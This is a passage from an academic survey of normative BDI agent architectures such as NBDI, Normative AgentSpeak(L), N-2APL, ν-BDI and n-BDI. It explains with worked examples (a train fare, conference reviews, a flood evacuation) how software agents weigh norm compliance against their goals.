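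Each experiment consisted of five tests of 500 steps, in which the share of norms that conflicted with the agents' goals rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. There were ten goals and ten norms, and an agent had at most three goals at a time. At each step, the program chose addressees and beneficiaries at random. An agent could fail to achieve a goal because it complied with a norm, because it was punished, or because another agent violated a norm that would have benefited it.

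In societies with only one type of agent, rebellious agents satisfied the smallest share of their goals because none of them did anything for the others. Social and social-selfish agents both did better than selfish ones, and social-selfish agents also complied with more norms than selfish ones.

In mixed societies, rebellious agents always satisfied more of their goals than the other type, because they benefited from the others' compliance and gave nothing in return. Selfish agents likewise did better than the social agents they lived with. But both types did better when more of the population was social. López y López concluded that no strategy is best in every society. She also suggested that exploited agents might leave, which would hurt their exploiters, but she did not simulate this.

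The program always carried out the punishments, yet the rebellious agents still did better than the others. This is weak evidence against punishment, because the program generated the punishments at random, so a punishment might not hinder anything the offender wanted. When there were no conflicts, no punishment could hinder any goal.

To check whether 500 steps were enough, López y López compared ten runs of that length with ten runs of 800 steps. In the social-selfish society, agents satisfied about 42% of their goals in the shorter runs, and the difference from the longer runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.145). In the mixture of selfish and rebellious agents, the difference was almost significant (p = 0.054), so it is less clear that 500 steps were enough there.

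### Norms in the NBDI cycle

Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, in *NBDI* (2011), put a similar comparison into specific steps of the deliberation cycle. NBDI stands for norm-belief-desire-intention. Its agents mainly pursue their own desires and follow norms when they decide to. In each pass of the cycle, an agent goes through these steps:

1. The belief and norm review function updates the agent's beliefs. It adopts a new norm if the norm applies to the agent, and turns norms on or off as their conditions change.
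2. The option generation function updates the agent's desires. It ignores norms, so the agent can still want something that a norm forbids.
3. The norm selection function scores each active norm, decides which ones to fulfil and which to violate, and resolves conflicts between them.
4. The norm filter adjusts the priorities of desires and plans. It raises them for whatever brings about a state that an accepted norm requires and lowers them for whatever brings about a forbidden state. The agent then chooses the desire and the plan with the highest priority.
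5. The action selection function carries out the plan.

In step 3, the agent calculates two scores for each norm, one for fulfilling it and one for violating it. The fulfilment score goes up by the priority of the state an obligation requires if the agent desires that state, and down by the priority of the state a prohibition forbids if the agent desires that state. Rewards add to this score the priorities of the desires they help with. The violation score depends on the punishment, which is itself an obligation or a prohibition. It goes down if the punishment forbids something the agent desires and up if the punishment requires something the agent desires. The agent fulfils the norm if the fulfilment score is at least as high as the violation score.

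Because NBDI adds priorities together, several small desires can outweigh a large one, which is impossible when only the most important goal counts.

### The evacuation

Neto and colleagues illustrate the architecture with a rescue agent that has to evacuate aid workers from a dangerous place. A commander controls the troops and helicopters, and uses them as rewards and punishments. Every element of a norm counts as 1:

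| Norm | Reward | Punishment | Fulfil | Violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evacuate workers who are in danger. | More troops, and land-based helicopters | Return some troops | +3 | −1 |
| 2. Do not evacuate workers in bad weather. | None | Return some helicopters of either type | −1 | −2 |
| 3. Do not use helicopters in bad weather. | More troops or land-based helicopters | Return some troops | +1 | −1 |

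When the weather is bad and workers are in danger, all three norms are active. The agent would prefer to fulfil each of them, but norms 1 and 2 conflict. Fulfilling norm 1 and violating norm 2 gives 3 − 2 = 1, while the reverse gives −1 − 1 = −2. The agent therefore evacuates the workers, and because it also accepts norm 3, it chooses a plan without helicopters.

The scores in the example don't match the published algorithm. Each punishment is an obligation to return equipment, and the example counts it as −1, but in the algorithm a punishment that is an obligation can only raise the score for violating a norm or leave it unchanged. If the agent followed the algorithm, each violation would score zero, and the agent would reject norm 2 straight away, since −1 is less than 0, and still fulfil norms 1 and 3. The outcome here is the same, but in general a fine that obliges the offender to pay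 would not deter an agent that uses the algorithm.

In the fare example, this makes little difference because the passenger decides to comply anyway. She doesn't desire a ticket for its own sake, so fulfilling the obligation scores zero. Being late doesn't lower the score, because the algorithm checks only whether she desires the required state and ignores side effects. Violating the norm scores zero or less unless she desires the punishment. Since a tie favours the norm, she accepts it on both days.

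Accepting the norm doesn't guarantee that she buys a ticket. In the López y López framework, she would add having a ticket to her goals, but NBDI's norm filter only changes the priorities of her existing desires and plans. In NBDI, she buys a ticket if one of her travel plans includes buying one and the norm gives that plan the highest priority.

The designer can make her consider the delay by writing the norm as a prohibition on boarding at once without a ticket, and giving her the desire to board that way. Fulfilling the norm then has a negative score, and she may violate it. So two versions of a norm that mean the same thing to a passenger can lead to different decisions in the program.

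Neto and colleagues implemented the architecture on Normative Jason, an extension of the Jason platform that they had presented the year before. They reported only the evacuation example and were still planning an experimental comparison with other designs.

### The expected-penalty rule

Neither framework takes into account how likely a punishment is. An agent can do so with a simple rule, which is to comply when

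```
p × F > C
```

where `p` is the chance of detection, `F` is the penalty and `C` is the cost of complying. The left side is the expected penalty, meaning the average penalty per violation over many violations.

In the fare example, the rule leads to a different decision on each day, because complying on the rushed day also makes the passenger late:

| | Calm day | Rushed day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
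| Expected fine | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 0.10 × 60 = 6 |
| Decision | She buys a ticket. | She boards without one. |
| Break-even inspection rate | 3 / 60 = 5% | 7 / 60 ≈ 11.7% |

The break-even inspection rate, at which the two choices cost the same, is `C / F`. Below 5%, she never buys a ticket. Between 5% and about 11.7%, she buys one only when she has time, and above that she buys one on both days. If the operator kept inspections at 10%, it could get her to buy a ticket on both days by raising the fine above 70.

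The rule also allows for degrees of urgency, unlike the BOID agent's fixed order. If the passenger has an important appointment and rates the harm of being late at 40, the break-even rate is 43 / 60, or about 72%. If she is travelling to a dying relative and rates the harm above 57, she boards without a ticket even if she is certain to meet an inspector.

A passenger who believes the inspection rate is 4% will never buy a ticket, whatever the real rate. The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing 60 the same as a certain loss of 6. Someone who couldn't pay her rent after a fine of 60 might reasonably buy a ticket on the rushed day to avoid the risk. The rule covers only a single decision, whereas designs based on Markov decision processes, discussed later, calculate penalties over sequences of actions.

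López y López considered decision rules based on gains and losses, or on the chance of being caught, too specific to cover the different ways agents respond to norms. But she suggested that future work could add the probability of punishment to the reasoned imitation strategy.

### Keeping obligations for their own sake

Dignum and colleagues set out the expected-penalty rule in 2000 but objected that it leaves out the social norm of keeping one's obligations. If the operator dismisses its inspectors, the expected fine is zero, and a passenger who follows only this rule immediately stops buying tickets.

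López y López cites their model as one in which an agent fulfils an obligation only if the punishment is worse than complying, and treats it as a case of her pressured strategy. But they rejected that view as incomplete. A pressured agent would stop buying tickets when the inspectors left, just like one that follows the expected-penalty rule.

One could defend the rule by adding a term for the value of keeping an obligation:

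```
p × F + v > C
```

On the rushed day, the passenger buys a ticket if `v` is more than 1, or more than 7 if there are no inspectors. The value `v` represents the additional motive, but Dignum and colleagues also object to giving norms a fixed influence through a utility function. An agent may normally respect a norm against deleting files and still have good reason to delete a file that contains a virus. `v` would therefore have to depend on the circumstances, and the formula doesn't specify how.

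The López y López framework can represent the norm of keeping one's obligations as a social code, with no reward or punishment. But pressured and opportunistic agents reject any norm that carries no sanctions. A social agent accepts it, but only because it accepts all norms, so it would also buy a ticket while its relative was dying. Giving a pressured agent the personal goal of keeping its obligations doesn't help, because the agent considers the goals that compliance would hinder and those that punishment would hinder, but not those that the violation itself would defeat.

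The social-selfish agent comes closest. It complies with a norm that doesn't conflict with its goals even without punishment, so on the calm day it would buy a ticket from an operator without inspectors, provided it had no other use for the money. On the rushed day, buying a ticket conflicts with being punctual, so the agent boards without one if there is no effective punishment. Its respect for obligations therefore has no weight when they conflict with its goals. López y López acknowledges that people generally follow beneficial norms as ends in themselves, even without sanctions, and that her model doesn't specify when an agent should do so. The n-BDI architecture, described later, adds emotional motives for compliance.

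In NBDI, the passenger can have a desire to hold a ticket regardless of the fine, and the priority of that desire then counts in favour of complying. But the algorithm counts a desire only if it is identical to the state that the norm requires. A general desire to keep one's obligations would not match any such state, so the designer would have to add a separate desire for each obligation the agent respects.

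## Norms that change the choice of plan: Normative AgentSpeak(L), N-2APL, N-Jason and ν-BDI

A norm can also affect which plans an agent chooses without changing its goals. A passenger who learns that she needs a ticket still has to get to work, but some of her ways of getting there now violate a norm. In the strictest design, the agent removes those plans from its library. Other designs let it weigh a norm against its other commitments when it makes a schedule, or rank its plans by how well they comply.

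### Adding and suppressing plans

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck presented Normative AgentSpeak(L) in 2009. It extends AgentSpeak with actions that let an agent inspect and change its own plan library while it runs. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes how it works. The agent perceives norms as it perceives anything else, and each norm has an activation condition and an expiration condition. The agent may ignore a norm, but if it accepts one, it changes its library when the norm comes into force. It suppresses plans that would violate a prohibition and adds a plan to fulfil an obligation.

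Suppose a commuter has three plans for getting to work:

```
p1  +!at(work) : has(car)        <- drive_to(work).
p2  +!at(work) : running(train)  <- !at(station); ride_to(work).
p3  +!at(work) : true            <- walk_to(work).
```

Her city declares a smog alert, during which residents must not drive and must put out their wood stoves. If she accepts both norms, her library becomes:

```
p2  +!at(work) : running(train)  <- !at(station); ride_to(work).
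p3  +!at(work) : true            <- walk_to(work).
p4  +smog_alert : true           <- !out(stove).
```

An agent that uses the first applicable plan would drive before the alert and take the train during it. When the alert ends, both norms expire, so the agent restores `p1` and removes `p4`. The programmer doesn't have to know about smog alerts in advance, and the interpreter chooses among the remaining plans as before.

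This simplicity is a drawback when the agent has a good reason to break a norm. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the agent cannot choose to violate one. It decides only whether to accept the norm, and once it has accepted, it cannot use the forbidden plans until the norm expires. If the commuter had no plan except driving, her goal of getting to work would fail. Yan and colleagues therefore count Normative AgentSpeak(L) among the architectures that regiment norms.

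The norms are also coarse. According to Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, a norm can refer only to one very specific instance of a plan or to all its instances. If the city closed only zones 3 to 7 to cars, the designer would have to write five norms or ban driving in every zone.

### Scheduling goals and obligations together

N-2APL agents can violate a norm when complying would mean giving up something more important. In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) based the language on 2APL, an existing BDI language, and added deadlines, durations and sanctions. Their example is an agent that has agreed to review papers for a conference.

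An organisation outside the agent monitors the norms and, when an obligation's condition comes true, sends the agent the obligation, its deadline and its sanction. The reviewer, for instance, must return a review before the organisers notify the authors, or be blacklisted. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal with that deadline. The goal's priority is the importance of avoiding the sanction, so the agent doesn't have to care about the review itself. A prohibition gets its priority in the same way, but the agent checks the effects of its plans against it rather than adopting it as a goal.

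Every plan has a duration. Some plans are "atomic", which here means that the agent can't carry out two of them at once. Reviewing a paper is atomic, because the agent can't pay attention to another paper at the same time. Having lunch and taking a train are not atomic, so the agent can eat lunch on the train while it reviews a paper.

A set of plans is feasible if:

- every plan can finish by its deadline
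- no two atomic plans overlap
- no atomic plan interrupts another that is already running.

The agent commits to a feasible set that is "preference-maximal". This means that it has at least one of the following reasons for leaving out each of the other plans:

1. The plan can't meet its deadline even on its own.
2. The plan doesn't fit together with some of the chosen plans, and all of those are at least as important.
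3. The plan would violate a prohibition that is at least as important as the plan's goal.

The third reason allows the agent to leave out a plan that violates an important prohibition, but the definition does not require it to. The scheduling algorithm adds that requirement by dropping any plan that violates a prohibition more important than the plan.

The algorithm considers plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It tries to insert each atomic plan into the schedule in order of deadline, and keeps it only if every plan in the schedule would still finish on time. Suppose it is 9:00 and the reviewer has three atomic tasks:

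| Task | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a family emergency | High | 3 hours | 13:00 |
| Review for a major conference | Medium | 3 hours | 17:00 |
| Review for a workshop | Low | 2 hours | 15:00 |

The agent schedules the emergency from 9:00 to 12:00 and the conference review from 12:00 to 15:00. The workshop review has an earlier deadline than the conference review, so the agent tries placing it before the conference review, from 12:00 to 14:00. The conference review would then run from 14:00 to 17:00 and still meet its deadline, so the agent keeps all three tasks. The workshop review comes second even though it is the least important, because the agent uses priority to decide which tasks to schedule and deadlines to order them.

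If the emergency takes four hours, doing the workshop review first would push the end of the conference review to 18:00. The agent leaves out the workshop review and accepts the sanction. Submitting the review late would gain nothing, because N-2APL treats deadlines as hard and gives no value to a goal achieved after its deadline.

### What the N-2APL schedule leaves out

A preference-maximal schedule may not be the best one. Suppose the reviewer has four hours left and three reviews of equal priority, where one takes four hours and the others take two hours each. If it considers the long review first, it schedules that one and has no room for the others. The schedule is preference-maximal because each short review clashes with the long one, which has equal priority, but the agent returns one review when it could have returned two.

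Alechina and colleagues accept this because finding the best schedule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even when all the tasks have the same deadline, the problem is equivalent to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable selection of items into a limited space. Their own algorithm's running time grows only with the square of the number of plans.

That speed depends on several assumptions, including that the agent knows exactly how long each plan will take. In the first schedule above, the conference review finishes right at its deadline, so if the emergency overran by ten minutes, the agent would have to drop the workshop review.

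Another is that one high-priority item outweighs any number of lower ones. A reviewer that ranks the conference above workshops would be late for ten workshops to be on time for the conference. Alechina and colleagues don't think an agent can always put sanctions on a common scale. It may know that being late for a major conference is worse than being late for a workshop, but not whether it is as bad as being late for two. With a ranking, the agent doesn't need to know this, but it also can't use the information when it has it. BOID has the same limitation.

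Alechina and colleagues prove that the remaining restrictions are hard to relax. If prohibitions had their own deadlines, for example, scheduling would again become intractable. If an ordinary plan could contain an atomic part, either scheduling would become intractable or the agent, without information on how long each part takes, might commit to plans it later had to abandon.

N-Jason combines the two approaches. Yan and colleagues describe it as an extension of Normative AgentSpeak(L) that schedules the agent's intentions by deadline and priority. Jason on its own takes a step of each intention in turn, so an obligation due in two minutes gets no priority over one due tomorrow, and an agent that adds a plan for a new obligation may not finish it in time.

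### Restricting the values in a plan

ν-BDI takes its name from the Greek letter nu, which stands for norms and sounds like "new". Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, introduced it in 2012 to make norms more precise. A ν-BDI norm can include a numerical constraint, so a designer can close zones 3 to 7 with a single norm.

In their example, software assistants help a team respond to a flood. When flooding in a high-risk area X reaches a medium level, a plan isolates X, evacuates its people to an area Y and reroutes traffic through an area Z. One norm prohibits evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires traffic to go through a nearby area, with X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3.

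Before the agent chooses a plan, it goes through its library and annotates each step with the constraints of the norms that apply to it. It adds an obligation's constraint as it stands and a prohibition's constraint in negated form. If area 2 is flooding and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the plan becomes:

```
isolate(2)
evacuate(2, Y)   where  Y ≠ 3  and  Y ≠ 6
reroute(2, Z)    where  3 ≤ Z ≤ 5
```

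The agent collects these constraints and checks whether particular values satisfy them all. Evacuating people to area 4 and sending traffic through area 5 satisfies them. The agent checks the whole plan before adopting it, so it doesn't isolate an area and then discover that the next step violates a norm.

The published rule for negating constraints gives the wrong result when a prohibition covers a range. Suppose the agent must not evacuate people to areas 3 to 5, which is the constraint 3 ≤ Y and Y ≤ 5. The rule negates each half and adds both results, Y < 3 and Y > 5. No area satisfies both, so a ban on three areas would block every evacuation. The rule should join the negated halves with "or".

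### Ranking plans by compliance

In its simplest form, the 2012 design selects the first plan that complies with every norm. Meneguzzi and colleagues considered this inadequate because the agent can't do a task that requires a violation, can't break a norm when the gain would exceed the penalty, and doesn't look for a plan that fulfils more obligations than the first one. They therefore also let the agent rank its plans by utility, counting compliance as a gain and violation as a loss.

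The 2015 version keeps the ranking but replaces the annotations with a simulation. The agent works through each plan on a copy of its beliefs, updates the norms after every step and counts how many it has fulfilled or violated. This lets it detect norms that the plan itself activates. In the 2015 flood plan, isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates the prohibition on evacuating people there. Annotations based on the current norms would miss this prohibition because it isn't in force when the agent starts to choose a plan.

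This version of the plan ends by sending emergency services from area Z instead of rerouting traffic. Once area 1 is empty, a norm obliges the agent to send them from a nearby area, with 2 ≤ Z ≤ 4. The agent calculates:

```
utility = base utility + (f × fw) − (v × vw)
```

Here `f` is the number of norms the plan fulfils, `v` is the number it violates, and `fw` and `vw` are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. The base utility is the value of achieving the goal with that plan. In the example, the base utility is zero and both weights are 1. Areas 2 to 5 are not high-risk, and Y has to be lower than Z, which leaves six options:

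| Evacuate to | Send services from | Prohibition on area 2 | Obligation to use areas 2–4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends the services from area 4. The other options stay available, so if areas 3 and 4 had no room for evacuees, the agent would take people to area 2 despite the prohibition.

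A designer who wants strict compliance can set the base utility and the weight of fulfilment to zero and have the agent reject any plan with a negative score. The agent can then stop simulating a plan at its first violation. A less strict designer could allow a fixed number of violations.

The formula gives every violation the same weight, a simplification that Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge. Taking people into an unsafe area therefore counts the same as sending an ambulance from one area too far away. The simulation also assumes that every action succeeds, and the group left adding probabilities to future work.

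There is little evidence of how well ν-BDI performs. In 2015, Meneguzzi and colleagues wrote that they had tested it on a hypothetical evacuation, and that the computation needed to reason about norms stayed within reasonable bounds. They gave no running times or scores, and left a detailed analysis of the computation for later.

### Searching for the best way to carry out a plan

*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, which Oren, Vasconcelos and two colleagues published a year before their 2012 paper, reports some measurements for a related design. In this design, a plan is a tree in which some steps are compulsory and others are alternatives. To set up a refugee camp at position (X, Y), for example, an agent has to gather intelligence about the place, clear it or have another organisation clear it, and then build the camp and its roads.

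The steps share the same coordinates, so a norm about one of them affects the others. Suppose an agent that clears a site itself must choose one with X ≤ 8 and Y = 2. To comply, it has to choose such a site when it gathers the intelligence. In this design, an obligation limits how an agent performs an action but never requires it to perform one. An agent that has another organisation clear the site can therefore choose any position without violating the norm.

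The agent searches for the course of action with the highest utility. It extends the most promising partial plan first, and at each action it considers every combination of applicable norms it could comply with. In the worst case, search time grows exponentially, but the agent keeps the best complete plan it has found, so it can stop early and use that.

Oren and colleagues tested the design in a grid with one agent and two kinds of bomb, moderately and very dangerous. The agent had a single plan: scan the surroundings, move or stay put, and then do nothing, pick up a bomb or explode one up to two squares away. Ten rules created and removed norms. The norms required the agent to explode very dangerous bombs and pick up the others, and prohibited it from moving onto a very dangerous bomb or causing an explosion within one square of itself. The utilities were:

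| Event | Utility |
|---|---|
| Exploding a bomb | +10 |
| Picking up a bomb | +5 |
| Moving onto a very dangerous bomb | −1 |
| Exploding a bomb too close to itself | −100 |

They compared this agent with one that never violated a norm. When very dangerous bombs surrounded the compliant agent, it stayed where it was forever. The other agent moved onto one of the bombs, at a cost of 1, and from there exploded the bomb on the opposite side, which was now two squares away. It could then move around the grid.

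The two agents behaved differently only in this situation and in similar ones at the edges and corners, so the agent that could violate norms did only slightly better in randomly generated worlds. An ordinary BDI agent that ignored the norms did poorly because it often moved onto dangerous bombs and set off explosions nearby. Most of the benefit in this test came from taking norms into account at all rather than from being able to break them. A test with more situations in which compliance leads to a dead end could give a different result.

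Both norm-aware agents took about 13 seconds to choose an action on a 2.4 GHz computer, because they evaluated every possible way of carrying out the plan. Oren and colleagues suggested estimating the value of the remaining steps or discarding unpromising plans early, although the second method could miss the best plan.

### Do earlier designs restrict agents too much?

Both ν-BDI papers claim that earlier architectures interfere with an agent's reasoning and limit its autonomy more than the norms require. They cite NoA and Normative AgentSpeak(L), the second of which Meneguzzi and Luck had designed themselves.

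The flood example partly supports the claim. The prohibition on evacuating people to area 2 rules out three of the six options. An agent that suppressed the whole evacuation plan would lose all six, including the one that complies with both norms. But a designer using Normative AgentSpeak(L) could also write a norm against one specific instance of the plan. Writing one for each forbidden instance is tedious and error-prone, but it wouldn't restrict the agent more than necessary.

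A better reason for the complaint is that the agent can't violate a norm it has accepted, even one backed only by a fine. The agent is free to ignore the norm altogether, but that doesn't let it comply on most days and make an exception in an emergency.

The claim doesn't apply to N-2APL, whose agents violate norms for the sake of more important goals. In 2012, Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledged that N-2APL covered deadlines and explicit sanctions, which their own work did not. In 2015, they objected that it doesn't deal with conditional norms. The agent itself doesn't, but the system as a whole does, because the organisation checks a norm's conditions before sending it to the agent. BOID and the López y López framework also allow violations. According to Yan and colleagues, even NoA has an extension that marks the actions that would violate a norm and lets the agent decide whether to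 perform them.

ν-BDI itself can be just as restrictive. Its strict selection rules out violations as completely as suppression does, and under the faulty negation rule it would also reject harmless plans. With the ranking, how free the agent is depends on the weights. If the designer makes the weight of a violation large enough, the agent will never violate a norm while it has a compliant plan.

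### The passenger's plans

Suppose the passenger in the fare example has two plans for taking the train. She can board at once or buy a ticket first. A norm prohibits riding without a ticket.

If she uses Normative AgentSpeak(L) and accepts the norm, she suppresses the first plan. She then buys a ticket on both days and arrives late on the rushed day. She would do so whatever the size of the fine or the chance of an inspection, even if it meant missing the train to a dying relative. If she had only the original travel plan, which doesn't include buying a ticket, she would have no way to take the train. Designs that add the missing step to a plan avoid this.

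For an N-2APL passenger, the norm works better as an obligation to have a ticket before boarding. On the calm day, she has time to buy a ticket and still arrive on time, so she does both. On the rushed day, she does whichever is more important to her. If avoiding the fine ranks higher, she buys a ticket and drops the goal of being at work on time, because she can no longer meet its deadline. She then travels only if she also has another goal of getting to work, with a later deadline or no deadline.

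A ν-BDI passenger can compare amounts. Let the base utility of each plan be minus what it costs her in money and lateness, and let the weight of fulfilling a norm be zero. The result then depends on the weight of a violation:

| Plan | Calm day | Rushed day |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket, then board | −3 | −3 − 4 = −7 |
| Board at once, violation weight 6 | −6 | −6 |
| Board at once, violation weight 60 | −60 | −60 |

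With a weight of 6, the expected fine, she buys a ticket on the calm day and boards without one on the rushed day, as she would under the expected-penalty rule. With a weight of 60, the full fine, she buys a ticket on both days unless being late would harm her far more than usual. If the designer left every base utility at zero, as in the flood example, she would buy a ticket on both days because the delay wouldn't count.

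The designer has to work out the weight of 6, because a ν-BDI agent doesn't reason about the chance of an inspection. The same weight also applies to every norm the passenger is subject to. If the operator prohibited eating on the train, eating a sandwich on board would count against a plan as much as riding without a ticket.

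## Uncertain norms and degrees of desire: the n-BDI architecture

A passenger may have heard only from a stranger that she needs a ticket, and may not know whether the rule covers her. The designs described so far can't represent her doubt, because they store a belief as either present or absent, so a norm's condition either holds or doesn't. In n-BDI, short for normative BDI, every belief, desire, intention and norm carries a degree between 0 and 1. *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, the doctoral thesis of Criado Pacheco (who signs her papers as Criado), gives the fullest account.

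Her running example is a software assistant that plans car routes. A traffic norm obliges drivers to slow down in heavy rain. The assistant isn't sure how hard it is raining or whether its user will go by car. The user likes to show off his fast new car.

### Contexts and bridge rules

n-BDI extends a graded BDI model by Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra. It divides the agent into contexts, each a separate store with its own language and rules of inference:

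| Context | Contents |
|---|---|
| Belief | Statements, each with a degree of certainty |
| Desire | States the agent wants or wants to avoid, and how much |
| Intention | Desires paired with plans, graded by benefit after cost |
| Planner | Feasible plans and their costs |
| Communication | Messages received and actions to carry out |
| Reputation | How far the agent trusts other agents |
| Norm acquisition | Norms in force, each with a salience |
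| Norm compliance | Norm instances active now, each with a relevance |

A norm here is a general rule, such as "drivers must slow down in heavy rain". An instance applies that rule to one agent in one situation, such as "this driver must slow down in this area".

Bridge rules connect the contexts. Each takes premises from one or more contexts and puts its conclusion in another. Dignum and colleagues stored norms as beliefs. Criado Pacheco separates the two because an agent must accept a norm, judge its relevance and decide whether to comply, none of which it does with an ordinary belief.

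### Hearing about a norm

Salience is how active and important a norm is within a group, and it can differ between norms with similar penalties. Criado Pacheco observes that Spain has similar laws against speeding and driving without a seat belt, but that the authorities put more effort into catching speeders and the public takes speeding more seriously.

An n-BDI agent learns of norms through messages from other agents, called experts, who each state a norm and their estimate of its salience. The agent combines the estimates so that an expert who disagrees with the others has less influence:

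```
similarity  = 1 − average distance from the other experts' values
conflict    = similarity of reputation × (1 − similarity of opinion)
reliability = reputation × (1 − conflict)
salience    = average opinion, weighted by reliability
```

Suppose three experts, all with a reputation of 1, tell the passenger about the ticket norm and rate its salience at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their similarity of opinion is 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, so their reliability is also 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. Weighting the ratings by reliability gives a salience of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a plain average.

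The thesis has a small error in its example. The opinions are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the second expert is the outlier, but the calculation gives that expert's conflict level to the first. The result is 0.35 instead of the 0.33 that the formulas give. Weighting by reputation alone would give 0.34, so the error gives the outlier more influence than it would have had without the correction for conflict.

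An expert rates a norm's salience at 0 to report that it has been abolished. Salience therefore represents both how important a norm is and whether it exists. An agent that hears conflicting reports about whether a very serious norm exists can end up giving it a salience of 0.5, the same value that another agent gives a moderately important norm it is certain about.

### Deciding whether the norm applies

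A norm produces an instance when the agent believes, to some degree, that the norm's condition holds and that it has the role the norm addresses. Suppose the passenger is 80% sure that she will take the train, since a colleague might offer her a lift. She is 60% sure that the norm covers her, because some employers have arranged free travel for their staff. The bridge rule then works like this:

```
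Norm acquisition:  passengers who plan to ride must have a ticket   0.67
Belief:            I plan to ride                                   0.8
Belief:            I am a passenger under this norm                 0.6
---------------------------------------------------------------------
Norm compliance:   I must have a ticket                             0.86
```

The relevance of 0.86 comes from the two beliefs, with `a` and `b` as their degrees:

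```
relevance = a × b / (1 − a − b + 2 × a × b)
```

When the formula combines two degrees, they reinforce each other if both are above 0.5 and weaken each other if both are below it. A degree of 0.5 has no effect. Criado Pacheco chose the formula for this behaviour, but it is better suited to combining two pieces of evidence for the same fact than two conditions that must both be true. The passenger must both ride and be covered by the norm, and the chance of both is at most 60%. In the thesis's example, the assistant is 75% sure of heavy rain and 50% sure that its user is driving, and the formula gives a relevance of 0.75.

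Certainty about one condition distorts the result further. If the assistant were certain that its user was driving, the relevance would be 1 even with a 5% chance of heavy rain, because combining 1 with any degree above zero gives 1.

When the agent comes to believe that a norm instance has expired, it subtracts the degree of that belief from the instance's relevance, and removes the instance when its relevance reaches zero.

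### Self-interest, sanctions and shame

The agent now has to decide whether it is willing to comply. The method is that of Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, who follow the social theorist Jon Elster in explaining compliance by self-interest, expected sanctions and emotion. Each factor has a value from −1 to 1, and the agent's willingness is their weighted average:

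```
willingness = (w1 × interest + w2 × expectation + w3 × emotion)
              / (w1 + w2 + w3)
```

Interest is how much the agent wants what the norm requires. Expectation combines its desire for the reward with its desire to avoid the penalty. The basic version assumes that compliance always brings the reward and violation always brings the penalty, but Criado and colleagues say that an agent that knows the probability of each should weight them by it.

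Emotion combines shame with fear. The agent predicts what a person would feel after violating the norm, but doesn't have these emotions itself. Shame equals the norm's salience, so it reflects how seriously the group takes the norm, and the weight `w3` determines how much the agent cares. Fear is the average undesirability of the consequences the agent foresees, weighted by their probabilities. A negative value means hope, since a violation can also have attractive results. If shame is `s` and fear is a positive `f`, their combined value is `s + f − s × f`.

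If willingness is above a threshold, which is 0.1 in most of the examples, the agent creates a desire to comply. If it is below −0.1, the agent creates a desire to do the opposite. In between, the agent ignores the norm and acts on its existing desires.

The driver's dislike of slowing down is 0.9, which gives an interest of −0.9. He cares little about fines, so expectation is 0.25. He badly wants to avoid an accident, and the assistant thinks that failing to slow down has a 25% chance of causing one. The emotion value is 1. With equal weights, willingness is (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.12, just enough to comply.

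The 25% probability of an accident does not affect this result. Fear is a weighted average, and with a single consequence the weight cancels out (0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1). An accident with a probability of one in a million would cause the same fear. Because fear is already at its maximum, salience has no effect either. The thesis sets salience at 0.35 and the 2013 paper sets it at 1, but the result is 0.12 in both. If fear were 0.25, the emotion value in the thesis would be 0.51, willingness would be −0.05, and the assistant would ignore the norm.

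Dividing the amounts in the passenger's fare example by 60 puts them on the same scale. The ticket becomes 0.05, the ticket plus lateness 0.12, and the fine 1, or 0.10 when weighted by the chance of an inspection. Her shame is 0.67. Her fear is zero because she foresees no consequence other than the fine, which expectation already covers.

| Factors she considers | Calm day | Rushed day |
|---|---|---|
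| Self-interest | −0.05: ignores the norm | −0.12: violates it |
| Expectation | 0.10: ignores | 0.10: ignores |
| Self-interest and expectation | 0.03: ignores | −0.01: ignores |
| Emotion | 0.67: complies | 0.67: complies |
| All three | 0.24: complies | 0.22: complies |

A passenger who considers self-interest and expectation boards without a ticket even on the calm day, although she would buy one under the expected-penalty rule. Complying is slightly better for her, but not by enough to pass the threshold, so she ignores the norm and acts on her desire to keep her money.

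The passenger who considers all three factors would still buy a ticket on the rushed day if the operator dismissed its inspectors, because her willingness would be 0.18. But if she were travelling to a dying relative, her interest would be −1 and her willingness −0.08, so she would ignore the norm and board without a ticket. A selfish BOID agent wouldn't buy the ticket in the first case, because it has no reason to once the threat has gone, and a social one couldn't ignore the norm in the second. An n-BDI agent can do both because shame affects its decision but can be outweighed.

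### From willingness to intention

The agent calculates the degree of the new desire by combining relevance and willingness with the same formula it used for relevance. On the calm day, the passenger's relevance of 0.86 and willingness of 0.24 give a desire of 0.65 for a ticket. On the rushed day, her desire is 0.62. The assistant's desire to slow down is 0.29.

Again, certainty overrides the other value. If the passenger were sure that the norm applied to her, her desire for a ticket would be 1 even if her willingness barely exceeded the threshold. In this formula, knowing that a norm applies can therefore substitute for a strong desire to follow it, although the two are different.

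The planner then looks for ways to satisfy the desire, and another bridge rule subtracts the cost of each plan:

```
intention = h( u(desire) − cost of the plan )
```

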